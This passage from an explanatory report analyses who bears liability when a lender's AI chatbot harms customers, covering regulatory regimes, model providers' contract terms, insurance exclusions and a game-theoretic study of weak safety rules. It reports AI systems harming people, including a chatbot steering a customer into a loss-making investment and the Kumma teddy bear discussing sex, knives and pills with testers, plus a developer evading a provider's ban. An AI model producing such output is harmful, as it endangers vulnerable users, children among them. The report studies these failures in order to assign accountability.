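India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers banking and other financial services and lets customers claim for deficient service, including negligence that causes loss, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that gives false information about a refund policy. The act's product liability rules, which are the natural basis for a claim against a model's developer, exclude economic loss. A customer who lost savings can therefore claim from the firm that provided the service but probably not from the model's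 developer.

The act also excludes free services. A borrower who pays interest could argue that the chatbot is part of a paid service, but a visitor without an account could not. Kumar and colleagues found no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts, which they attribute to limited technical capacity and low awareness among consumers. SEBI does not regulate ordinary lending, so Regulation 16C would not apply to the lender in the running example. It would apply if a stockbroker offered the chatbot.

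Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued more detailed guidance in November 2024. Its circular on generative AI language models applies to licensed firms whether they build the model, get it from a group company or buy it from outside. Senior management remains responsible throughout. The SFC treats investment advice and recommendations to clients as high-risk uses, and expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client.

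A firm that buys its model must investigate the supplier before using the model and monitor the supplier afterwards, including how the supplier manages model risk. The SFC also expects the firm to test from the user's input to the final output, with related components such as content filters in place. The firm can run this test without seeing inside the model or the filter, and repeating it after each update would catch Failure C.

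The SFC can fine a licensed firm, suspend its licence and discipline its responsible officers. An investor can take a claim of up to HK$1 million to the Financial Dispute Resolution Centre, which first tries mediation and then arbitration.

| Regime | Whom the supervisor can sanction | How a customer might recover lost savings |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Consumer Duty, outsourcing rules, senior managers regime | The firm and its senior managers | Financial Ombudsman Service, or court for breaches of some rules |
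| EU: DORA | The financial firm, and a critical supplier that refuses to cooperate with its overseer | Not under DORA; national law and complaints bodies |
| US banks: federal guidance | The bank and, in some cases, its service providers | Restitution if an agency orders it, or state consumer law |
| US brokers: FINRA | The broker and its staff | FINRA arbitration |
| India: SEBI regulation 16C | The regulated firm | Consumer claim for a deficient service, if the service was not free |
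| Hong Kong: SFC circular | The licensed firm and its responsible officers | Dispute Resolution Centre, up to HK$1 million, or court |

### The customer who lost savings

Suppose the lender is British. A customer with £9,000 in savings asks the chatbot how to clear a credit-card debt faster, follows its answer, moves the money into a risky investment and loses £6,000.

In Failure A, the model drafts the bad advice and the lender's filter misses it. The lender may also have acted outside its licence, because recommending a specific investment to an individual is normally a regulated activity and many lenders have no permission for it. A system prompt that rules out investment tips helps show that the lender tried to comply, but the customer still received one.

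The ombudsman would ask what the chatbot told the customer, whether relying on that was reasonable, and what the customer would otherwise have done. If the money would have stayed in a savings account, a fair award would be £6,000 plus the lost interest. The award could be smaller if the customer had ignored a clear and specific warning. The ombudsman does not need to decide whether the model or the filter was more to blame, because the lender is responsible to the customer for both.

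In Failure B, the filter deleted the model's correct warning that the investment could lose most of its value. The customer has to persuade the ombudsman that the warning would have changed the decision. The best evidence is the log of the model's draft, which the customer has never seen and may not know about. The Consumer Duty requires firms to give customers the information they need to make informed decisions, so deleting a warning can be as serious a breach as giving bad advice. A lender that measures only the harmful answers its filter misses would not discover this failure.

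In Failure C, compensation and sanction would be decided on different grounds. The ombudsman would probably order the same payment as in Failure A, because the customer dealt only with the lender and had no say in its choice of supplier. The FCA would look at the lender's conduct, including whether it had negotiated notice of updates. As in negligence, the lender has a credible defence if the harm occurred the day after an unannounced update, but it still has to pay the customer. The Indian rule has no exception for a supplier's update either, so a broker in the same position would be responsible for the output.

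A sanction is most likely in Failure D, where the lender switched off a built-in safeguard. If the provider's documentation warned against doing so, the lender's files contain evidence that the harm was foreseeable. The FCA would want to know who approved the change and why, so this failure poses the greatest risk to a senior manager. If nobody senior had approved it, that would point to weak controls.

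In the United States, the result would depend much more on the type of firm. A broker's customer could start arbitration on their own, while a bank's customer would need an agency willing to act or a suitable state law.

### How far the rules reach the model provider

In all four failures, the customer's remedy under these rules is against the lender. Financial regulation can still affect model providers, because supervisors can oversee some technology suppliers directly.

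The EU has gone furthest in supervising technology suppliers directly. Under DORA, the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities designate suppliers as critical, based mainly on how much the financial system depends on them. Their first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host other companies' foundation models. Their parent groups also make their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. If a bank rents a model through one of these clouds, the host is therefore under direct supervision, but the company that trained the model may not be.

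A lead overseer can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and issue recommendations. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A supplier that only rejects a recommendation does not face this penalty, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of its service. That power may be hard to use, because ordering banks to leave a major cloud at short notice could cause the disruption that the law aims to prevent.

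Designation creates no duty to the banks' customers. The overseer is concerned with security, continuity and the risk created when many banks depend on one supplier. It might ask a cloud company how the company tests updates before release, but it would not investigate why a chatbot told one borrower to gamble with savings. It also cannot order the supplier to compensate that borrower.

Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, under which the Treasury designates suppliers and the financial regulators supervise them. It came into force in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had designated no suppliers, and the Treasury Committee urged the authorities to bring in the major AI and cloud providers. The regime is meant to protect financial stability, so designation would not let the lender's customer take a model provider to the ombudsman.

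American agencies have some powers over suppliers that do not depend on a list. The Bank Service Company Act lets the banking agencies examine services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them. The CFPB has authority over "service providers" that supply a material service in connection with a consumer financial product, and it can seek restitution from them. The definition excludes support services of a kind that businesses generally buy. A model provider that sells the same access to law firms, schools and banks would rely on that exclusion. Its argument would be much weaker if its engineers had helped design a money-help chatbot for lenders, as would the argument of a vendor that built one specifically for them.

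A model provider can also become a regulated firm through what it does. If its own assistant gave consumers personal investment advice in Britain, the provider might need authorisation, and the Consumer Duty would then apply to it. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) sets expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA can enforce these expectations against a technology provider only if the provider carries on a regulated activity or breaks a rule that binds everyone, such as the restriction on financial promotions.

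The boundary of FCA regulation may move. The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned on the future of AI in retail finance, recommended that the regulator "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", as International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* reports. The industry group TheCityUK has asked for clarity on how existing rules apply when unregulated technology providers are involved. For now, the review's position is that firms remain responsible for customer outcomes even when AI systems act autonomously, according to Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*. A lender that has compensated a customer can recover the money from the model provider only if their contract or the general law allows it.

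## How contracts move the cost between the two firms

When a lender pays an injured customer, the general law usually lets it recover the model provider's share of the compensation from the provider. A contract can reduce that claim to almost nothing, and a lender that accepts a provider's standard terms online has normally agreed to such a contract. Large banks can negotiate better terms, but small lenders usually cannot.

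### What the standard terms contain

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement cover businesses that build products on the two companies' models. The Anthropic terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' contracts. The OpenAI clauses in the table come from the agreement dated 1 May 2025. OpenAI replaced that agreement on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), so a lender should check which version it signed.

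| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service matches its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" |
| Cap on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Provider covers the customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
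| Customer covers the provider for | Claims related to inputs, or to uses that the provider prohibits | Claims related to the customer's application, its content, or its breach of the agreement |
| Checks the customer must make | Whether outputs suit the use and need human review | Whether outputs are accurate and appropriate for the use |

OpenAI's promise that its product matches its documentation would help a lender if the documentation described a filter that was not running. It would not help much if the filter ran as described but missed a message, unless the documentation gave an error rate. TermScout, a contract analysis company, reported in March 2025 that only 17% of AI contracts included even this limited warranty.

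Caps are much more common. TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability. According to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI's 2026 agreement keeps the 12-month limit, and ConductAtlas quotes a clause from Cohere, another model provider, that also sets the limit at 12 months' fees. Such a cap depends on how much the lender spent, not on how much harm the model can do. A lender that paid $8,000 for its model last year could recover at most $8,000, even if the model had contributed to a death. Providers can reply that they could not charge so little per conversation if every customer could claim millions.

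A cap may not cover every kind of claim. The lender's right to make the provider share the cost of an injury, called contribution, comes from the general law, not from the contract. OpenAI's 2025 cap applies to liability "under the Agreement", so a lender could argue that its contribution claim falls outside the cap. That argument would be harder to make against Anthropic, whose cap covers damages "arising out of or related to" the terms and expressly includes negligence and strict product liability. Both companies also exclude liability for indirect losses. If a court treated the money the lender paid its customer as an indirect loss, the lender might not recover even the capped amount.

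The terms also do little about Failure C, in which a model update makes the lender's old filter ineffective. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI has to notify customers only when an update materially reduces the service's functionality. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement. A new model that answers equally well but in different words would not trigger the notice. Anthropic's commercial terms provide for 30 days' notice of most changes to the terms but do not mention notice of new model versions. A lender that tunes its filter to one version therefore needs its own clause on updates.

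### Indemnities in each direction

The providers' indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, for example when a publisher sues the lender because the chatbot copied the publisher's text. They do not cover an injured customer's claim. Two thirds of the AI vendors in TermScout's figures offered no intellectual property indemnity.

The lender's indemnity to OpenAI is much broader. The 2025 agreement requires the lender to defend OpenAI against third-party claims related to the lender's applications, including the money-help chatbot, and to pay the resulting damages and reasonable legal fees. If the customer who suffered psychological injury sued OpenAI over Failure A, OpenAI could pass the whole claim to the lender, even though the model wrote the harmful text. The lender could resist, because courts in many places require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's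 carelessness.

Anthropic's indemnity clause covers claims related to "Inputs", which the terms define to include messages from the lender's own customers. Since every answer responds to a message, a broad reading would cover nearly every claim about the chatbot. A narrower reading would cover only claims about the content of the messages, such as a complaint that the lender uploaded private data. This reading fits better with the separate clause on prohibited uses. Anthropic's terms also exclude an indemnity to the extent that the claim arises from the protected company's own violation of law. A lender might argue that supplying a defective model is such a violation, but that is far from certain.

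In both contracts the cap applies to both sides but does not cover indemnities. This favors the provider when a chatbot hurts somebody, because the cap protects the provider, which has no indemnity to pay, while the lender may owe an indemnity without limit.

The rules on use add to the lender's exposure. Anthropic requires customers to tell their own users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently. Such a notice is awkward in a chatbot that explains debts to worried people, and it would not cure a defect under EU law, but leaving it out would breach the contract. OpenAI's 2025 agreement prohibits customers from bypassing the service's protective measures, so the lender breaches it in Failure D, where it switches off a built-in safeguard, unless OpenAI itself offered the switch. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make the customer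 responsible for overseeing OpenAI's own agents and for their actions. A lender that let such an agent move its customers' money would already have accepted responsibility for any mistaken transfer.

### Protection that depends on the safety layer

Some providers cover a customer only if the customer keeps certain safeguards in place. Microsoft (2024) promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants and its Azure OpenAI Service, and to pay any judgment or settlement, if the customers used the guardrails and content filters in its products.

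Firms that can configure the safety system themselves have to meet more detailed conditions, which Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists. For a chatbot that generates open-ended text, the lender would have to:

- include a system prompt that tells the model to avoid copyright infringement;
- test the finished product for copied content, deal with any significant copying that continues, and keep the report;
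- set the filter for protected text to block;
- set the filter for jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions, to block as well.

If the lender uses a faster setting that shows its customers text before the filter checks it, Microsoft does not cover text that the filter later flags as protected. Microsoft gives existing customers six months to meet new requirements. To have Microsoft take over a claim, a customer must show that it complied, so the lender needs its settings history and test report here too.

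Suppose the lender finds that the jailbreak filter blocks too many harmless questions and sets it to flag messages without blocking them. A publisher then sues because the chatbot reproduced several pages of a guide to debt. The filter had nothing to do with the copying, but the lender would probably lose its protection, which depends on implementing every required mitigation. The rule gives lenders a strong reason to leave the filters on, but it can be harsh when the missing control would have made no difference.

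OpenAI's indemnity for output has a similar condition. It does not apply if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides, or if the output was modified or used in combination with another company's products. If the lender's own output filter cut a warning or a source's name from an answer that copied a newspaper column, OpenAI could argue that the lender had modified the output and lost its indemnity. Anthropic has similar exclusions, but they apply only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the modification or combination, so the filter would matter only if it had contributed to the infringement.

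A provider could offer the same kind of bargain for injuries, covering a lender that had run specified tests, kept the built-in safeguards on and logged its conversations. None of the terms described here does so. One likely reason is that this risk is much harder to price, because a filter can compare text with known works, but nobody can reliably say in advance which sentence will harm a person in distress.

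### Cutting off a customer

A provider can also stop serving a firm whose product it considers unsafe. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking its usage policy, and the terms exclude liability for any resulting loss. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows suspension for breach of its policies, without prior notice when reasonably necessary. A lender could therefore lose its chatbot within a day and have no claim for the disruption.

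OpenAI used this power in November 2025 against FoloToy, the Singaporean maker of a talking teddy bear called Kumma. On 13 November the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported that the bear had discussed sexual topics in graphic detail and told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches (Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025)). The next day PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended the developer (CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025)). OpenAI confirmed the suspension and said FoloToy had violated its policies (OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025)).

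The bear ran GPT-4o by default, and that model produced the sexual conversations. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the bear's owner could instead select a model from Mistral, a French company, and that some of the advice about knives, pills and matches came from tests with that model. To sue the right provider, a child hurt by a match would have had to find out which model was running that day.

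FoloToy had suspended its own sales for a safety audit, but by 27 November it was selling the bear again for $99. According to its website, the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore also found two GPT-5.1 models among the options in FoloToy's customer portal. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore reports that FoloToy was still advertising those models by March 2026, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. It is unclear which company was right.

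PIRG then tested how easily a new developer could get access. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers built a simulated talking bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. A ban is therefore easy to evade unless the provider checks who is opening the new account.

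OpenAI has taken the position that toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe. Its contracts divide the work that way, but they do not bind a child who is injured. A provider that has suspended a firm for unsafe output would also find it hard to argue in a negligence case that the firm's next failure was unforeseeable.

### A $2 million award

Suppose a court awards an injured customer $2,000,000 and finds the model provider 60% responsible and the lender 40%. Each is liable for the whole sum, and the customer collects it from the lender. Without a contract, the lender could recover 60%, or $1,200,000, from the provider and would bear $800,000 itself. But the contract caps the provider's liability at the $100,000 in fees the lender paid over the past year. If the cap applies to the claim, the lender recovers $100,000, or 5% of the award, and bears the remaining $1,900,000.

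Suppose the customer collects from the provider, which holds a full indemnity from the lender. If the lender can pay, it bears the entire $2,000,000. If it has only $300,000, the provider recovers that much and bears the remaining $1,700,000.

| Who pays the customer | Contract and finances | Provider bears | Lender bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | No cap | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| Lender | Cap of $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,900,000 |
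| Provider | No indemnity, lender can pay | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| Provider | Full indemnity, lender can pay | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Provider | Full indemnity, lender has $300,000 | $1,700,000 | $300,000 |

If a contract contains both the cap and the indemnity, a lender that can pay bears at least 95% of the award whichever company the customer sues. The court's finding on responsibility then has almost no effect on how the two firms split the award.

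The last row shows that the indemnity is worth little against a poor lender. Without it, the provider could have claimed the lender's 40% share, $800,000, and would still have received only $300,000. A provider that wants real protection has to check its customers' finances or require them to carry insurance, and few providers can do that for thousands of small accounts.

The cap also limits total liability across all claims. If the same update injures ten customers and each wins $2,000,000, the lender owes $20,000,000 but can still recover only $100,000.

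### Limits on what the firms can agree

The EU product liability directive bars companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. The provider's cap therefore has no effect on a customer who sues the provider directly. But the directive does not stop the cap from applying when the lender later seeks the provider's share of the compensation.

The directive's waiver for small software makers is more likely to help the vendor of a small lender's filter than the provider of a foundation model. If the filter's maker was 30% responsible for the $2,000,000 award, a lender that had agreed to the waiver could not recover that maker's $600,000. A lender could argue that waivers for large firms must be invalid because the directive permits this waiver only for small ones. The German government's view that existing contract law already allowed such waivers suggests they can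 be valid, but courts have not settled the question.

General contract law sets other limits, which depend heavily on the law governing the contract. Anthropic's terms choose Irish law and arbitration in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Californian law for everyone else. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt a company from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that the section also voids clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. A provider that carelessly released a bad update could still rely on its liability cap.

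The EU directive on unfair contract terms protects consumers, so the lender cannot use it against its provider. The lender's customers can use it against the lender, for example if the chatbot's terms of use exclude all liability for wrong answers. German courts also review standard terms between businesses and often refuse to enforce broad caps. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many caps in standard terms to be reasonable. But businesses can largely avoid the act by choosing a foreign law for their contract, unless they do so mainly to evade it. A British lender that accepts a contract under Irish law may therefore have less protection than it expects. English contribution law also expressly lets companies limit or exclude claims against each other by contract.

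The AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would go further by voiding certain waivers between the firms, and the model bill would also void indemnities that favour the developer. If a court treated the $100,000 cap as a forbidden waiver, the lender in the example would recover $1,200,000 and bear $800,000. A provider that had paid the customer could claim the full $2,000,000 from a solvent lender with the indemnity, but only $800,000 without it. If the lender had only $300,000, the provider could collect no more than that with or without the indemnity.

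The EU AI Act does not regulate which firm bears the cost. Any voluntary model terms that the AI Office recommends would cover information and assistance, so a supplier could adopt all of them and keep its liability cap. Suppose the lender uses its chatbot for credit scoring, a supplier withholds test results it had promised to share, and a regulator fines the lender €500,000. The cap would still apply to the lender's claim against the supplier, and in some countries the lender could not pass on the fine at all.

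### Insurance

Liability insurance often pays costs that the examples so far assume each firm pays itself, but some insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower version removes only the last of these. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

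An insurance exclusion changes the result of the reverse example. Suppose the lender has $300,000 of its own and a liability policy that pays up to $1,000,000. The provider pays the customer $2,000,000 and recovers $1,300,000 under the lender's indemnity, so it bears $700,000. If the policy excludes generative AI, the provider recovers only $300,000 and bears $1,700,000. The indemnity's value to the provider therefore depends partly on the wording of the lender's insurance policy, which the provider may never have seen.

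Many insurance policies also exclude liability that a firm has taken on only by contract. The lender's own 40% share of the award may then be insured, while the 60% it promised to cover for the provider is not. A lender should show its insurer the indemnity clause before signing.

The exclusions are worst for customers who lost savings, because they can usually claim only against the lender. If the lender is small and uninsured, they may go unpaid unless a public compensation scheme covers the loss. An injured customer is better off if the model was defective, because the provider must then pay the whole award even if the lender cannot pay.

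Specialist insurance covers some of these risks. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy suits Failure C, because the filter's performance drops measurably after the update. It would be less useful in Failure A if the filter had always missed three harmful answers in ten, since the insurer would have measured that rate at the start. An insurer that tests the chatbot before setting a price needs the same error rates and settings history that the lender would need to defend itself in court. Firms cannot insure against every loss. For example, the FCA does not allow them to insure against its fines.

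## Whether downstream controls weaken the model provider's incentive to make models safe

A model provider that can use liability caps and indemnities to pass almost all the cost of an injury to its customers has less financial reason to prevent the injury. Laws that put safety duties only on the lender raise the same concern, because if everyone expects the lender to catch the model's errors, the provider may spend less on preventing them.

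### The cheapest avoider

An argument in the economics of law, associated with Guido Calabresi, is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. That is often the lender, because it knows its customers and decides when staff step in. The provider would have to spend far more to learn the same things about thousands of customers. A lender that expects to pay for harm will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

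The argument works well for Failure D, in which the lender switches off a built-in safeguard, and for Failure B if the lender's own filter deletes a correct warning, because the provider could hardly have prevented either. It works less well for Failure A, in which the model writes harmful text and the filter misses it, because either company can reduce the risk by taking care, and both together can reduce it further.

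Suppose an injury would cost 1,000 and each company can take one precaution for 15. The provider can do extra safety training, and the lender can use a better filter.

| Who takes the precaution | Chance of injury | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One company | 5% | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Both companies | 1% | 10 | 30 | 40 |

If only the lender is liable, it buys the filter because that reduces its costs from 100 to 65. The provider pays no damages either way, so it skips the training, and the total cost stays at 65. If each company pays half of any damages, the training costs the provider 15 but saves it 20 by reducing its expected share from 25 to 5. The lender faces the same figures, so both act and the total cost falls to 40.

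The split can be unequal. Both companies act as long as each pays more than 37.5% of the damages, so a court that held the provider 60% responsible and the lender 40% would give both enough reason to act. A liability cap that reduced the provider's share to 5% would leave the provider without enough reason, because the training would save it only 2 and cost 15.

The cheapest-avoider argument is right when the two precautions largely duplicate each other. If both together reduced the chance of injury only to 4%, the second would prevent 10 of expected harm at a cost of 15, so it would be better for one company to act alone. This could happen if the provider and the lender both ran filters that recognised the same obvious phrases. Safety training and a filter seem to overlap less. In Stamatis and colleagues' audit of the chatbot Ash, the model itself made up for nearly all of the classifier's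 misses.

The companies could also reach the total cost of 40 by contract, even if the lender alone is liable. The provider's training is worth 40 to the lender and costs the provider 15, so both gain at any price in between. At a price of 25, the lender's total cost falls from 65 to 50 and the provider makes a profit of 10. But the lender will pay only if it can check that the provider did the training, because otherwise the provider could take the 25 and do nothing. A lender can test a model for harmful answers before it signs, but the provider may replace the model a few months later, and the standard terms include no guaranteed error rate.

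### How a weak safety rule can backfire

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory to examine the related question of what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study on 20 July 2026 (Yildirim, 2026, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*).

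The provider moves first and raises the technology's safety from zero to b₀. An integrating firm, which Laufer and colleagues call a domain specialist, then raises it further to b₁. It can add safety but cannot remove any. The finished product earns revenue of r·b₁, so a safer product earns more, and the provider receives a share d of that revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, which makes every further step more expensive than the last. The payoffs are:

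- for the provider, d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²
- for the integrating firm, (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. In the simplest example, r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1, d is 0.5, and the lender can be the integrating firm. The units are abstract and do not correspond to any measured error rate.

Without regulation, the lender earns an extra 0.5 for every unit of safety and stops adding safety when the next step would cost more than it earns. It therefore adds 0.25, however much the provider has added. The provider faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company's payoff is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

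If a regulator requires the lender's finished product to reach 0.49 but sets no requirement for the provider, the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The provider can now invest nothing, because the lender has to reach 0.49 on its own to sell the product. The provider's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves the 0.0625 it used to spend on safety, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The lender now spends 0.2401 on safety and keeps only 0.0049, but it stays in the market because that is better than nothing.

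Without the rule, the provider would lose by doing this, because the lender would add only its usual 0.25 and the provider would earn only 0.125. The rule guarantees that someone else will make up the shortfall. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this with a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers, who could then relax their own quality controls.

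A drop of 0.01 is tiny, but a somewhat lower minimum reduces safety more. In this example, the provider gains by investing nothing under any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50, so a minimum of 0.38 would make the product 24% less safe than no rule at all. Below 0.375, the provider keeps investing and the rule changes nothing. The harmful range also depends on the revenue split, and shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.50 if the provider receives 20% instead of half.

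The companies might respond to the rule by renegotiating their revenue shares, which Laufer and colleagues allow for in their proof. Under the 0.49 minimum, the two companies' combined payoff is largest when the provider gets 87.75% of the revenue. The provider then invests 0.245, almost as much as before. This divides the work more sensibly, but the product still only reaches 0.49.

### Why minimum standards for both companies can help both

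Laufer and colleagues then set a minimum safety level of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the finished product. Safety doubles to 1, and both payoffs rise from 0.1875 to 0.25. The table compares this with the earlier cases and two further rules, worked out from the same formulas.

| Rule | Provider adds | Lender adds | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Lender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
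| Lender must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Lender must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and lender 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Companies earn more when a regulator restricts their choices. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. Their combined payoff is highest when each adds 0.5.

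They could agree to do this, but the lender moves last. Once the provider has invested 0.5, the lender earns 0.3125 if it adds only its usual 0.25, and 0.25 if it keeps its promise. If the lender breaks its promise, the provider earns 0.125, less than it would have earned without the agreement. The provider can foresee this, so it never makes the larger investment. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. A legal minimum for both companies solves it because neither can go back on its promise, and Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device.

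The table also qualifies Yildirim's popular account of the result, which reported that rules must be strict and must cover both the model's developer and the companies that apply it. In the simple game, a strict rule for the lender alone also raises safety to 1, but it leaves the lender with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive the lender out of the market. The total cost of the safety work is also higher than when the companies share it equally. A rule for the provider alone raises safety too, and it never backfires, according to the June 2025 revision of the paper by Laufer and colleagues.

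The general theorem covers any game of this form in which both companies receive some of the revenue, whatever their costs. In every such game, some minimum safety level for the integrating firm, set below what the companies would reach unregulated, makes the product less safe. A companion theorem proves that minimums slightly above what both companies would choose on their own leave both with higher payoffs. The June revision extends these results to a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. There, some minimum still makes the product less safe whenever the companies would invest in both without regulation, as long as work on one does not make work on the other too expensive. The theorems prove that harmful minimums exist, but not that regulators are likely to choose one.

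But a regulator could accidentally set the kind of minimum that can backfire in the game. It might want to force the worst lenders to improve without burdening the good ones, and so set the minimum a little below what good lenders already achieve.

### From minimum standards to damages

Most of the rules that apply to the lender's chatbot today work through compensation rather than a minimum standard. A minimum standard would force the lender to replace all the safety that the provider leaves out, up to the required level, whereas a lender that has to pay damages can replace part of it and pay for the extra harm. Laufer cautions in the Fast Company Middle East article that the game does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

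Laufer and colleagues do not include damages in their game, but adding them shows how the lender's liability affects both firms' investment. Suppose that there is no minimum standard and that the lender alone pays expected damages of half of (1 − b₁)², which fall to zero when the product's safety, b₁, reaches 1. With the other figures unchanged, the provider takes advantage of the lender's liability and reduces its investment from 0.25 to 0.17. The lender increases its own from 0.25 to 0.44, so the product's safety still rises from 0.50 to 0.61.

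If the companies share the same damages equally, the provider invests 0.28, the lender invests 0.34 and safety reaches 0.62. The product is only slightly safer than before, but the companies' combined payoff rises from 0.31 to 0.35 because they divide the work better. These figures depend on the formula for damages, so they are only an illustration. They suggest that the provider is still tempted to do less when the companies are liable for damages, but that the product need not become less safe than it would be without liability.

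Liability for damages can still work like a minimum standard if a company owes nothing once its product reaches a certain level of safety. Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is either defective or not. If courts treated compliance with a particular technical standard as proof that a chatbot was safe enough, lenders would have a strong reason to meet the standard and little reason to exceed it. A provider could then supply a less safe model and rely on lenders to bring the chatbot up to the standard.

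Negligence is less open to this problem because a court judges the lender's own conduct. A lender that has tested and monitored its chatbot with reasonable care does not have to make up for every weakness in the model, so the provider cannot count on it to do so. Customers can also bring a negligence claim against the provider. In the example with the injury that costs 1,000, if a court can tell whether each company took its precaution, a provider that skipped the training while the lender installed the filter would save 15 but face expected damages of 50. It would therefore do the training. Both companies would then take their precautions, and customers would bear the remaining expected harm of 10. However, customers rarely have the evidence to show what a provider left out of its training.

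### What the game leaves out

#### Reputation and market rewards

The game assumes that safer products earn more, which is not always true. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in its 1956 safety campaign and gained no competitive advantage from them. If customers do not pay for safety at all, the companies in the game invest nothing in it without regulation, so a weak rule cannot reduce their investment. A weak rule can therefore backfire only in markets where providers already have a commercial reason to make their models safe.

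Providers of well-known models have a reason to keep their safeguards strong even if the law makes their customers responsible, partly because they may expect bad publicity. A scandal at one customer can cost the provider sales elsewhere, which the game leaves out because its provider cares about only one product's revenue. When researchers found that the Kumma teddy bear talked about sex and knives, news reports named OpenAI as well as the toymaker. This reason is weaker if the public never learns which model a product uses, and banks rarely advertise which model their chatbots use.

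#### Many customers and rival providers

Laufer and colleagues mostly analyse a provider with one customer, but a real provider sells the same model to thousands. Suppose it has 100 equal customers and a rule covers only the lender, with a minimum just below the safety the lender's product already reaches. The lender no longer gives the provider a reason to make the model safer, but the other 99 customers still do. Under the game's formulas, the provider reduces its investment in safety by only 1%. With three equal customers, it would reduce that investment by a third, and the two products outside the rule would become less safe too. A rule for one sector should therefore weaken the provider's incentives less than a rule for every downstream product.

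The game also has no rival providers. A lender left with a payoff of 0.0049 would look for a better model elsewhere, and the threat of losing customers would limit how far a provider could cut back on safety. But this threat works only if lenders can compare how safe the models are, and rivals whose customers face the same rule have the same incentive to cut back. Laufer and colleagues' revision leaves competition among providers and among integrating firms to future research.

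#### Safety that a filter cannot replace

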